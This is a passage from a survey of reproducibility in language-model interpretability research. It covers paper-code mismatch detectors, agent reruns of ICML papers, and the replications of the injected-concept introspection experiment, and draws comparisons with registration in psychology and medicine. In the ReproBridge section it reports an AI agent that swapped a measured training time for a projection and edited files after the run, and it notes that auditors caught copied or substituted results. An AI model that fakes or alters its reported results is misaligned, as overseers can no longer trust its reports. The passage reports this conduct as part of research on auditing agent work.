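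Each of 22 models was given every paper with its code and asked to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real ones, or 46.7%. The models did worst when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. In a steering experiment, that step could be a filter that drops garbled answers before scoring, which is among the mismatches readers would most want to know about.

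Even 46.7% may be too high. People had accepted 124 mismatches, but only 92 remained after Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 checked each one against the paper and code and humans settled the cases where the two models disagreed. This check would have removed any real mismatch that neither model could recognise, even when told where to look. The test also excludes ordinary bugs, so little can be inferred from it about errors such as the miscalculated TruthfulQA score for DoLa.

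False alarms were less of a problem. Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 224 reports, covering 20 papers, that didn't correspond to any known mismatch. Of these reports, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct, compared with 67% of a smaller open model's. Baumgärtner and Gurevych argue that misses are more dangerous, because a human can discard a false alarm, but a missed mismatch gives false assurance that the paper and code agree.

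In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blame many of the misses on searching in one direction. A model tends to take a statement from the paper and look for the matching code, so it never comes across code that the paper doesn't mention. Their system, Dude, has some agents search from the paper to the code and others from the code to the paper. Searching both ways also produces more false alarms, since most code is too trivial to mention in a paper. Dude therefore filters out unimportant steps, and its agents recheck cases where one of them may have read too much into a vague sentence.

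With GPT-5.4, Dude found 74 of the 92 real mismatches, while GPT-5.4 alone found 54. The newer model therefore accounts for part of the improvement on the original 43, although Liu and colleagues also used a different LLM judge to decide what counted as a match. On 20 newer papers, Dude reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, while a simpler team of agents reported 46 valid and 21 invalid.

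The results on the 92 mismatches are probably somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues tested different numbers of rechecking rounds on these same mismatches, and performance stopped improving after two rounds, their default. They also organised the search by the six categories that Baumgärtner and Gurevych had used to classify the mismatches. The 20 recent papers are a better test of false alarms, but they can't show how many mismatches Dude missed, because nobody knows how many those papers contain.

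The Dude preprint appears to contain a mismatch. One table gives an F1 score of 0.9367, but the main results give 0.8655 for the same setup. F1 combines recall (the share of mismatches found) with precision (the share of reports that are right). Precision for this setup is 93.67%, so the table probably shows precision mislabelled as F1.

### Rerunning the experiments

Code that matches a paper's description may still not produce the published numbers. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 36 ICML 2026 machine learning papers that had public code and covered many topics. Five people each reran the main experiments. Of 1,463 published measurements, 70% were compatible with the reruns and 12.5% differed. Another 12.7% could not be rerun because of missing files, software conflicts or faulty code. A further 4.4% needed too much computing power, or data or models with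 restricted access.

ReproBridge is a system of agents that repairs a paper's code and packages it with the right software versions, scripts to launch each experiment and a written guide. In one repository, a data-loading script had labelled all 10,000 validation images as the same class. The error score on those images was 8.90 with the original code and 2.29 after the repair, close to the published 2.30. Across four AI models, agents succeeded on 76% of the measurements that the human reruns had confirmed when they worked from the original code, and on 93% when they worked from the repaired packages. A package can also pass on a wrong decision, and agents did worse with the package on three to six of the 36 papers, depending on the model.

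A matching number isn't enough to count as a success, because agents sometimes produce one without doing the experiment. One agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds, replaced it with a projection of 206 seconds for the full dataset, and edited the files after the run had finished. Wang and colleagues therefore had another AI system audit the records for copied, altered or substituted results. Two people checked 818 outcomes by hand and found 39 that should not have counted. OpenAI's Codex caught 31 of these and Claude 24, and each wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes.

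The table lists the accuracy of these tools. The ReproBridge auditors check for invalid runs instead of mismatches between paper and code, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Tool | Source | Known faults | Faults found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baumgärtner and Gurevych | 129 mismatches in 20 papers | 41% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | Baumgärtner and Gurevych | The same 129 | 51% | 88% |
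| GPT-5.4 alone | Liu and colleagues | 92 mismatches | 59% | 92% |
| Dude with GPT-5.4 | Liu and colleagues | The same 92 | 80% | 94% |
| Claude as auditor | Wang and colleagues | 39 invalid results | 62% | 86% |
| Codex as auditor | Wang and colleagues | The same 39 | 79% | 89% |

All six tools have much higher precision than recall. Their reports are worth following up, but the absence of a report isn't evidence that a paper is sound.

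### Testing a claim without its code

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system of agents that investigates how AI models work could replicate papers' claims. They gave the system the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers but withheld the papers and their code, so it had to use its own experiments.

Three human experts graded the resulting experiments. Mechanist scored 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis, ahead of two other systems on all four. It did worse on safety papers, averaging 67%. These percentages measure the quality of the experiments, not the share of the 16 claims that held up. An experiment that contradicts the original paper can still get a good mark if the system explains the difference plausibly.

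Withholding a paper from an agent doesn't guarantee independence either, since the agent's language model may have been trained on it. Bai and colleagues suspect that memorization explains why their agent, while replicating a well-known result, reported strong support for a circuit that had failed its test. Testing agents on claims published after the model's training data ends would be safer.

A failed replication by an agent is also hard to interpret, because the claim may be false or the agent may have steered at the wrong layer. The agent should first show that its method can detect a known effect. SteerCheck's positive control, a French vector, served this purpose.

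### Checklists and public review

Most papers receive none of these checks before publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors to submit a checklist covering whether the paper gives enough detail to reproduce the main results, whether the code and data are available, and whether the results have error bars. Authors fill in the answers themselves and can explain why an item doesn't apply.

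NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 1,420 in 2013, according to figures that Bai and colleagues cite. Their reviewers needed 3.35 hours for a human repository. At that rate, checking the answers for every submission once would take about 72,000 hours, or some 40 years of full-time work. A conference could instead check a random sample, which would at least give authors a reason to answer carefully.

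The checklist still has some value, because it reminds authors of things they may have forgotten, such as error bars, and gives reviewers a specific statement to question. In the MechEvalAgent study, none of the 20 agent-written projects passed the check for uncertainty, and four of the ten human repositories failed it.

Lan and colleagues, who described the dispute over how small networks combine group operations, propose continuous public review of interpretability research, with shared guidelines. Review before publication would probably not have resolved that dispute, since it took a third study to reconcile the first two. A public review that stays open could link all three studies, so a reader who finds the first also finds the correction.

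The main risk of guidelines is false assurance. A study can satisfy every item and still be wrong, and researchers learn to write for the checklist. Li and Li's limit on harm, which Qwen3-8B could not have failed, shows that even careful authors can include an item that tests nothing. The question "Did you compare with a null direction?" has the same weakness, because one random vector at a lower dose would justify a "yes". It would be better to ask how many null directions were used, how the doses were matched and where the results are stored. A reviewer could check those answers and see whether the comparison was suitable.

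### Who repeats a safety result?

Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies, argues for rerunning safety results on each new model. Tests by Da Silva and colleagues, in which steering methods failed on many new models, support this. A developer who relies on an older finding, for example that a certain vector reduces sycophancy without other harm, is therefore making an assumption that a new test could easily contradict.

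Repaired packages can also save money when tests are repeated. ReproBridge spent about $140 per paper on fees for the AI model that built the packages. For three of the four models that reused them, the savings cover this cost after 8 to 13 rounds of reuse, not counting GPU costs. The fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is so cheap to run that it would need about 76 rounds. With several new models to test each year, a popular safety experiment might reach 8 to 13 rounds within a few years.

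However, a steering experiment has to be adapted to each new model, because the vector must be rebuilt and the best layer and dose will differ. A package would therefore need a rule for choosing the layer and dose, like the one in a registration. If a company doesn't release its model's weights, only that company can run the experiment.

The rewards for this work are weak. A team that confirms a known result has little new to publish, and a team that contradicts one may face a long argument over whether the mistake was its own. There are a few exceptions. The ML Reproducibility Challenge invites people to repeat papers from leading conferences, and two information retrieval conferences have tracks for reproducibility studies. These venues supplied 50 of the 92 real mismatches that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected, and they found no comparable source outside computer science and AI. The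 other 42 came from users' complaints in code repositories, which readers of the original papers are unlikely to see.

Groups that release their data and code risk having their numbers questioned, which groups that keep everything private avoid. Noël could re-examine the work of two groups only because both had published their materials, which most groups don't do. Noël says that releasing the materials should count in a group's favour, even when someone then finds a problem in them.

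## One finding followed through its replications: detecting injected concepts

In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its Claude models sometimes reported that a researcher had altered their activations. At least eight teams and individuals have since tried versions of it on open-weight models. Some found the same effect, one found no effect, and others found it but attributed it to noise.

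Whether this finding replicated is three separate questions, which can have different answers: whether other models report injections at all, whether their reports depend on the concept injected, and whether such reports count as introspection.

### The original experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "dust", for example, he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In injection trials, he started adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the reply.

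An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about an injected concept, such as dust, could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, with a dose of 2. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of Anthropic's public models reported an injection in 100 trials. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which is far below 20%. He chose the layer and dose from a sweep, so the 20% is probably a little too high. But luck can't explain most of the successes, because the model had to name the right word without seeing a list.

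He also checked several other explanations. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". When he told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials, so the reports weren't just a way to bring up the injected concept. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

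The paper includes the prompts, word lists and judging instructions, which made the design easy to copy. The model was another matter.

### Do other models report injections?

Two attempts on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, had opposite results. In one, an independent researcher tested two concepts, love and all-caps text, at five injection strengths and with two versions of the prompt. None of the 400 injection trials met all of Lindsey's conditions, and none of the 80 control trials produced a false alarm. At low strengths the text was coherent but didn't include the concept, and at high strengths the model named the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the effect depends on how Anthropic trains its models.

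Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B. At the best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9%. Qwen's highest rates were 53.9% and 13.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (50 for Llama and 30 for Qwen).

The two results for Llama may not conflict, because the experiments differed in at least four ways:

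- **Layer.** The independent researcher mainly used layer 84 of 126, to match the position that worked best in Claude, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate at layer 30 and only 4.3% at layer 70. Copying the original setting faithfully may have been the mistake.
- **Denominator.** Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their percentages. They also dropped doses at which fewer than 5% of replies were coherent at some layer or the detection rate never reached 25%, which left doses 7 to 10 for Llama. If only one reply in five was coherent at some setting, 12.9% of the coherent replies would be 2.6% of all replies.
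- **Concepts.** Repeating two concepts 200 times each says little about other concepts, and some are much easier to detect than others. In a study of Gemma 3 27B described below, the detection rate was 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments".
- **Precision.** The independent researcher stored the weights as 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits they take up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory on the eight GPUs that the researcher rented. Rounding this coarse may have changed how the model responds to an injected vector.

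The researcher listed the precision and the choice of concepts among the possible reasons for the null result. Running "love" at layer 30, first in 8 bits and then in 16, would take little compute and help distinguish between the explanations.

The Gemma study is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026). With 500 concepts, the model reported about 39% of injections at the chosen setting and gave no false alarms with the standard prompt. The abstract reports no false alarms across "diverse prompts", but with two of the seven prompts tested, the model gave more false alarms and detected fewer injections. One of those two prompts didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual.

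Training also changed the result. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed an injection in 42% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers didn't distinguish between the two. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B across its published training stages and found that false alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower dose, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Someone replicating the experiment with the wrong version of a model could therefore find no effect or get many meaningless reports.

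The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with a stricter design. They steered the model only while it processed an opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model about it, so any sign of the injection had to come from the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens.

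With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, which most people would call a failed replication. The team then added a document that explained how a model might detect such a change and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. The best of the 24 prompts for Qwen reached 84% accuracy. It combined a vague question about whether a concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text.

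### Is the answer about the injection?

A vector that makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to everything will also make it claim to detect injections. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found exactly this in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO", which was −3.96 without an injection, and counted any increase as a detection. By this measure the model was right up to 97.3% of the time. But the same injections had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the setting with the highest accuracy, the difference rose by 3.19 for the question about injections and by 3.22 for the factual ones. (The model's typical answer was still "NO", since −3.96 plus 3.19 is −0.77.)

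According to Macar and colleagues, Godet had reported a similar shift on both kinds of question in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, but later found above-chance detection on a task that didn't involve answering yes or no. Hahami and colleagues found the same pattern. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, Llama 8B chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A general shift towards answering "yes" can't explain this accuracy. The model succeeded only when the concept was injected in the first few layers, where adding a vector may be close to changing the words themselves.

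*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post covering 14 open-weight models, proposes a different kind of noise. Injection seems to make models less sure of any answer, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes" and vice versa. Averaged across the 14 models, the shift on the injection question exceeded the shift on factual questions by only 0.01 logits. But this gap varied widely, from +4.14 for one small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular model, and it provides no evidence about Claude.

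The post also identifies a weakness in controls that count answers, as Lindsey's did. Suppose the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is −3 for the question about injections and −9 for "Is the Earth flat?", and that an injection adds 4 to both. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, their probabilities follow from

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}}$$

where $b$ is the difference. The probability of "yes" rises from 5% to 73% for the first question, but only from 0.01% to 0.7% for the second. The model appears to detect the injection and to stay sensible about the Earth, although the injection pushed both answers equally hard. A better control would use questions on which the model starts out equally confident.

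The Qwen2.5-Coder experiment has the same weakness. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is about 4.4 on the logit scale. A factual answer that started at 0.001% would still be below 0.1% after the same shift, so we can conclude little from the factual answers moving by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to some tricky questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 26 percentage points.

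Another comparison within the experiment suggests more convincingly that loss of confidence isn't the whole explanation. Without the explanatory document, the model started from a more confident "no" (0.2%), yet the injection moved it by only 0.4 on the logit scale. If injections simply weakened confident answers, the more confident "no" should have moved further. These figures are rough because they come from average probabilities. Random vectors of the same length also had almost no effect.

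### Does the model know which concept it was?

A model may detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. *Introspection or entropy?* tested this by injecting one concept, such as "masquerades", and asking about another, such as "oceans". None of the 14 models answered "yes" significantly more often when asked about the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald reached a similar conclusion from the models' wrong guesses. When Qwen3 235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. The right guesses may come from the steering itself, which makes the injected word more likely to appear in what the model writes next.

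Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided that problem by removing the vector before asking. One of them made this point in a reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, whose experiments had left the steering on while the model answered. The team gave Qwen2.5-Coder a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from the activations after layer 62 of 64. In the best of the 24 prompt conditions, the choice was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

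Lederman and Mahowald are still not persuaded, because an earlier injection might make a word more probable without the model recognising it as injected. A researcher could test this by showing the model the same list after the same injection and asking it to pick any item. If it picks "programming" just as often, its success in the original task isn't evidence that it can identify injections.

### When does detection count as introspection?

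Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that influence passing through text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as the model's own, rather than from translating the state directly into words. He acknowledges that he didn't demonstrate this last condition directly.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examine whether models detect that their activations were altered or only that something is odd. The original design can't separate the two, because both are true in exactly the same trials. The team added trials without any injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. The original effect replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, but both models also reported injections in many of the new trials. When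 "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

This is good evidence that these models react to something more general than tampering with their activations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out self-monitoring, because a system could monitor its own state without identifying what caused that state. They also accept that passing the test wouldn't have proved introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long could detect many injections without representing anything about itself.

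*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts detecting an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report doesn't merely translate it into an answer. Lederman and Mahowald also call detection without knowledge of the content a form of introspection, and they compare it to a theory of human self-knowledge in which people notice that something happened and then invent the details. *Introspection or entropy?* takes the same lack of knowledge as evidence that models fail the test. More trials won't resolve this disagreement, since both sides accept that models can detect an injected concept without identifying it.

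Looking inside the model rules out some explanations. Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma that promote the answer "no" and become less active when someone injects a vector. When they reset these features to their unsteered values in steered runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the features' steered values into unsteered runs produced false detections in up to 25.1% of cases. The mechanism is therefore more complex than a single direction that means "yes", but these results don't settle whether the model represents its own state.

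The two studies of mechanisms also differ on which components detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma and that detection relied mainly on MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three model families. Disabling both sets of components in the same model, with the same prompt and vectors, would show whether the accounts conflict or describe different steps.

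### What records and a fixed rule could settle

The experiments differ in so many respects that comparing their headline percentages is almost meaningless.

| Study | Model | Prompt | Layer and dose | Scoring | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Explains injection, then asks | Best of a sweep | Judge, four conditions | Unrelated questions, random vectors |
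| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 235B | Nearly the same | Results for every layer | Judge, coherent replies only | Questions about other models and absurd claims |
| Independent attempt | Llama 3.1 405B in 8 bits | The same and one variant | Later layers, several doses | Judge, four conditions | Trials without injection |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B and others | The same and six variants | Best setting for detecting and naming | Judge, detection and naming separately | Earlier training stages |
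| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and two others | 24 versions, steering off | Layers 21–42, one dose | Probability of "yes" | Unrelated questions, random vectors |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Asks about one sentence | 40 combinations | Change in logits | Factual questions |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | 14 models | Explains injection, demands yes or no | 35 combinations | Change in logits | Factual, mismatched and inverted questions |
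| Singh and colleagues | Five models | Two or three possible answers | Best setting, then run again | Answer chosen | Manipulated prompts |

Rescoring the stored replies would settle some of the disagreement without new experiments. The independent researcher published the judged replies for Llama 405B, so anyone can score them by the looser standard of Lederman and Mahowald. Someone with the full replies from the larger study could apply the four conditions to them and count the incoherent text as failures. The same judge should score both sets, because the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and Lederman and Mahowald used the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

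A decision rule registered in advance would help with choices that are hard to defend afterwards. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. For their later experiments, they chose layers and doses at which this rarely happened. That is reasonable, but they made the choice after seeing the results. Even at one of these settings, Qwen agreed in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Claims about its own injections were more common than either. How much more common they have to be is the sort of threshold that a registration can fix. (An earlier version of the paper interpreted the questions about other models differently, and the authors explain in an appendix why they changed their minds.)

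A rule for the next replication might require the team to:

1. choose the layer and dose on 25 of the original words and test on the other 25;
2. count every reply, including gibberish;
3. find at least 10 percentage points more detections than with random vectors at matched doses;
4. find a larger logit shift than on control questions with the same starting confidence.

This would show whether a model reports injections and whether a general loss of confidence could explain those reports. Adding mismatched concepts would test whether the model can identify which concept was injected. No threshold can establish whether the result is introspection, but a team can state beforehand which definition of introspection it is using.

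### What closed weights prevent

None of the open-weight studies reran the original experiment. Singh and colleagues say they couldn't replicate it directly because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model. Anyone with a subscription can put Lindsey's question to a Claude model Anthropic still offers, but injecting a vector requires access to the model's activations.

A result on another model therefore can't confirm or refute the 20% figure. That would take a test of the original model, which only Anthropic can run. The objections have also changed since 2025, and nobody outside the company can test whether Claude confuses a manipulated prompt with an injection, or whether its "yes" answers hold up when compared with a control question that has the same starting confidence.

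Anthropic could run these tests itself and publish every reply. Its researchers can also work on open models. Macar and colleagues, a team that includes Anthropic staff, used Gemma and released their code, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun their experiments on how detection works.

Anthropic's July 2026 study of a "global workspace" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 received outside scrutiny much earlier. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to the whole brain. As Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each direction in Claude's activations influences the words it later writes, averaged over many contexts. They use the term "J-space" for the set of directions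 that the model is ready to put into words. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish text, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but still continued the text in Spanish.

Anthropic invited comments from several experts, among them Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, so readers had evidence from outside Anthropic alongside the original claims. A successful replication of this kind shows that the method can work on models other than Claude and gives others a model on which to test objections, but it doesn't check the measurements on Claude.

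The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed drafts with Lindsey in May and June 2026 and asked for further tests, which they had to rely on Anthropic to run. They suspected, for example, that the estimate of about 25 concepts active at once was too high because several words could belong to one idea. Anthropic then ran further analyses and found about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache mark the passages in their commentary that discuss results added after their first draft, so readers can see which evidence came later.

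## What carries over from psychology, medicine and neuroscience, and what does not

Psychologists and medical researchers were registering their studies and repeating each other's experiments long before anyone steered a language model. The argument for borrowing their methods has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers in those fields could choose among many defensible analyses, and journals mostly published successes, so many published findings were false or exaggerated.
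2. Registration and open data reduced this harm.
3. Experiments on language models leave researchers at least as much choice.
4. Registration and open data should therefore help there too.

### Failed replications and their causes

The evidence that many published findings were unreliable is strong. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the effects were half as large. A newer project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 of them (55%) held up. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as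 large as the published one, so bad luck can't explain most of the failures. (The rise from 36% to 55% isn't evidence of improvement, because the two projects covered different fields and years.)

We can't tell from these rates what went wrong. Suppose a real but small effect gives each study a 36% chance of a significant result, and journals publish only the significant results. The published effects will then average about 1.65 times the true effect. Exact repeats will reach significance 36% of the time and find effects that average about 60% of the published size. This looks much like the psychology results, although nobody in the example changed an analysis. The right remedy depends on the cause. Registering an analysis limits what a researcher can do with the data, but an unpublished study will stay unknown unless someone searches the registry for it.

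Brain imaging offers more direct evidence of flexible analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans and the same nine hypotheses. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the scans came from 108 people and that each hypothesis was a yes-or-no question about activity in one brain region. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their answers varied considerably, even between teams whose intermediate brain maps were highly correlated. Every team had the hypotheses in advance, so preregistering the hypotheses but not the analysis would not have prevented the disagreement.

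Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend reporting several analyses of the same data. This advice carries over to model experiments almost unchanged, because rescoring stored text takes little work. A team can count garbled answers in every reasonable way, use two or three judges, and report the range of results next to the registered result.

### What registration has been shown to do

The best-known evidence that registration helps comes from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) found that the results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers.

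This is an association, and the format probably doesn't explain all of it. Suppose the true success rate is 44% in both groups. Out of 100 ordinary studies, 56 would fail. For 96% of the published ones to be successes, about 54 of those 56 failures would have to stay unpublished. If every study were published, researchers would have to turn about 52 of the failures into successes. Selection that severe is possible, but it seems more likely that the hypotheses differed as well, since researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a claim. Scheel and colleagues describe reduced bias only as a plausible factor. In the 2023 thesis *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony noted that there was little evidence that the format works as intended, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers. Matching can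 remove differences in topic, but not differences in why researchers chose the format.

A registered report also combines a fixed plan with a journal's promise to publish the results. A steering team that uploads its plan to a public registry gets no such promise, so the 44% figure is weak evidence about what its registration will achieve.

Researchers who study language models could test the effect of pre-registration directly. An organiser could give 40 teams the same model and the same question, ask a random half to pre-register, and then retest every reported effect on prompts that no team has seen. If pre-registration works, the effects reported by the teams that pre-registered should shrink less than the others. The same experiment in psychology would need new volunteers for each of the 40 teams.

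### Registrations that nobody checks

Many countries require researchers to register clinical trials and name the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether five leading medical journals required trial reports to follow those lists. They compared the reports of all 67 trials that the journals published in six weeks of 2015 with the registered plans.

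In 58 of the trials (87%), the report contained undisclosed departures from the plan. The trials registered 97 primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and reported 76% of them correctly. They reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes, and added 365 outcomes without labelling them as new.

One undeclared minor outcome was enough for a trial to count toward the 87%, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes mattered, so the figure isn't a rate of wrong conclusions. The 13 trials that left out at least one registered primary outcome are more worrying.

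The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter. In one reply, quoted in *COMPare*, editors called pre-specification important but "not an altar at which to worship". That objection fails because the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorsed allow researchers to change outcomes if they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had ended, and disclosed that they had.

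Registration alone didn't prevent undeclared changes. It made them detectable, but checking each trial took one to seven hours. Model researchers should therefore both register their studies and check them against the registrations. They already have a precedent in the GRIM test, a check that carried over from psychology. Checking may be easier for them than in medicine, since software can compare a registered dose or exclusion rule with the released code, although current tools still miss many mismatches. It is also worth keeping every earlier version of a registration, as medicine's largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, does. This let the team look up the outcomes registered before a trial began.

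### A retracted argument for rigour

In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), which had seemed to offer the missing evidence that rigorous methods make findings replicable. One reason was that its authors had wrongly claimed to have registered the main analyses. The paper described 16 new findings from four coordinated laboratories that used large samples, pre-registration and open methods. Their replicability was 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses, according to a news report copied in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*.

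In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer compared the paper with its registration. They explain that the project originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it decline. It found no support for this, and the project's authors moved most of those results to the supplement. The replicability analyses in the published paper were not registered.

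The design couldn't have shown that rigour was the cause anyway, because there was no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way. The comparison with earlier projects was also unsound. Jessica (2023) relays the critics' point in a statistics blog post, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, that the paper's measure of replicability departed from earlier definitions in three ways. She later served as a reviewer in the journal's investigation. The paper also claimed that its pilot studies were registered, but she describes looking for those registrations and finding only a handful in her 2024 post, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*.

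The retraction removes evidence that registration works, but it isn't evidence that registration fails. The critics could identify the registered hypothesis because the project's files were public, but the investigation took more than seven months and relied on volunteers. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on the 2024 post, argues that registration makes it harder to get apparently strong results from bad science but can't make the science good.

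The word "pre-registered" usually describes a whole study, but readers of steering papers need to know which claims were in the plan. In this case, a table linking each claim to a line of the registration would have exposed the problem before publication.

### Cheap reruns

Experiments on language models involve as much choice as those in psychology, since a search over layers and doses can cover hundreds of settings. It is harder to say how selectively researchers publish the results, because there seems to be no count for steering papers like the one Scheel and colleagues made for psychology. Even if all three premises hold, the same remedies may not work as well, because a model differs from a volunteer or a patient in several ways.

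A registration date is weaker evidence for an experiment on a language model than for a drug trial. A secret pilot of a drug trial would leave behind patients, invoices and an ethics application, whereas a secret run on a model leaves no such trace. But a model is easier to retest. Anyone with the weights can write 200 new questions and test the claim the same afternoon, so an outsider's test on new prompts can replace trust in the date.

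Statistical significance is also less informative when data are easy to collect. Psychologists responded to failed replications partly by demanding larger samples, because small studies miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. A steering team can collect as many answers as it likes. Suppose it collects 50,000 answers with steering and 50,000 without, using different questions for each, and the share of sycophantic answers falls from 35% to 34%. The p-value is below 0.001, but no user would notice the difference. A minimum effect size, such as 10 percentage points, is therefore even more important in a registration for a model experiment than in one for a study of people.

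### What counts as one observation?

Twenty answers from one volunteer don't count as twenty volunteers. Similarly, if a team samples 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, it has 1,000 answers but much less information than 1,000 separate prompts would give. Some prompts will draw a sycophantic answer almost every time and others almost never, so the answers to one prompt resemble each other. For $k$ prompts with $m$ answers each, the effective number of independent observations is

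$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth

$$\frac{50 \times 20}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} = \frac{1{,}000}{10.5} \approx 95$$

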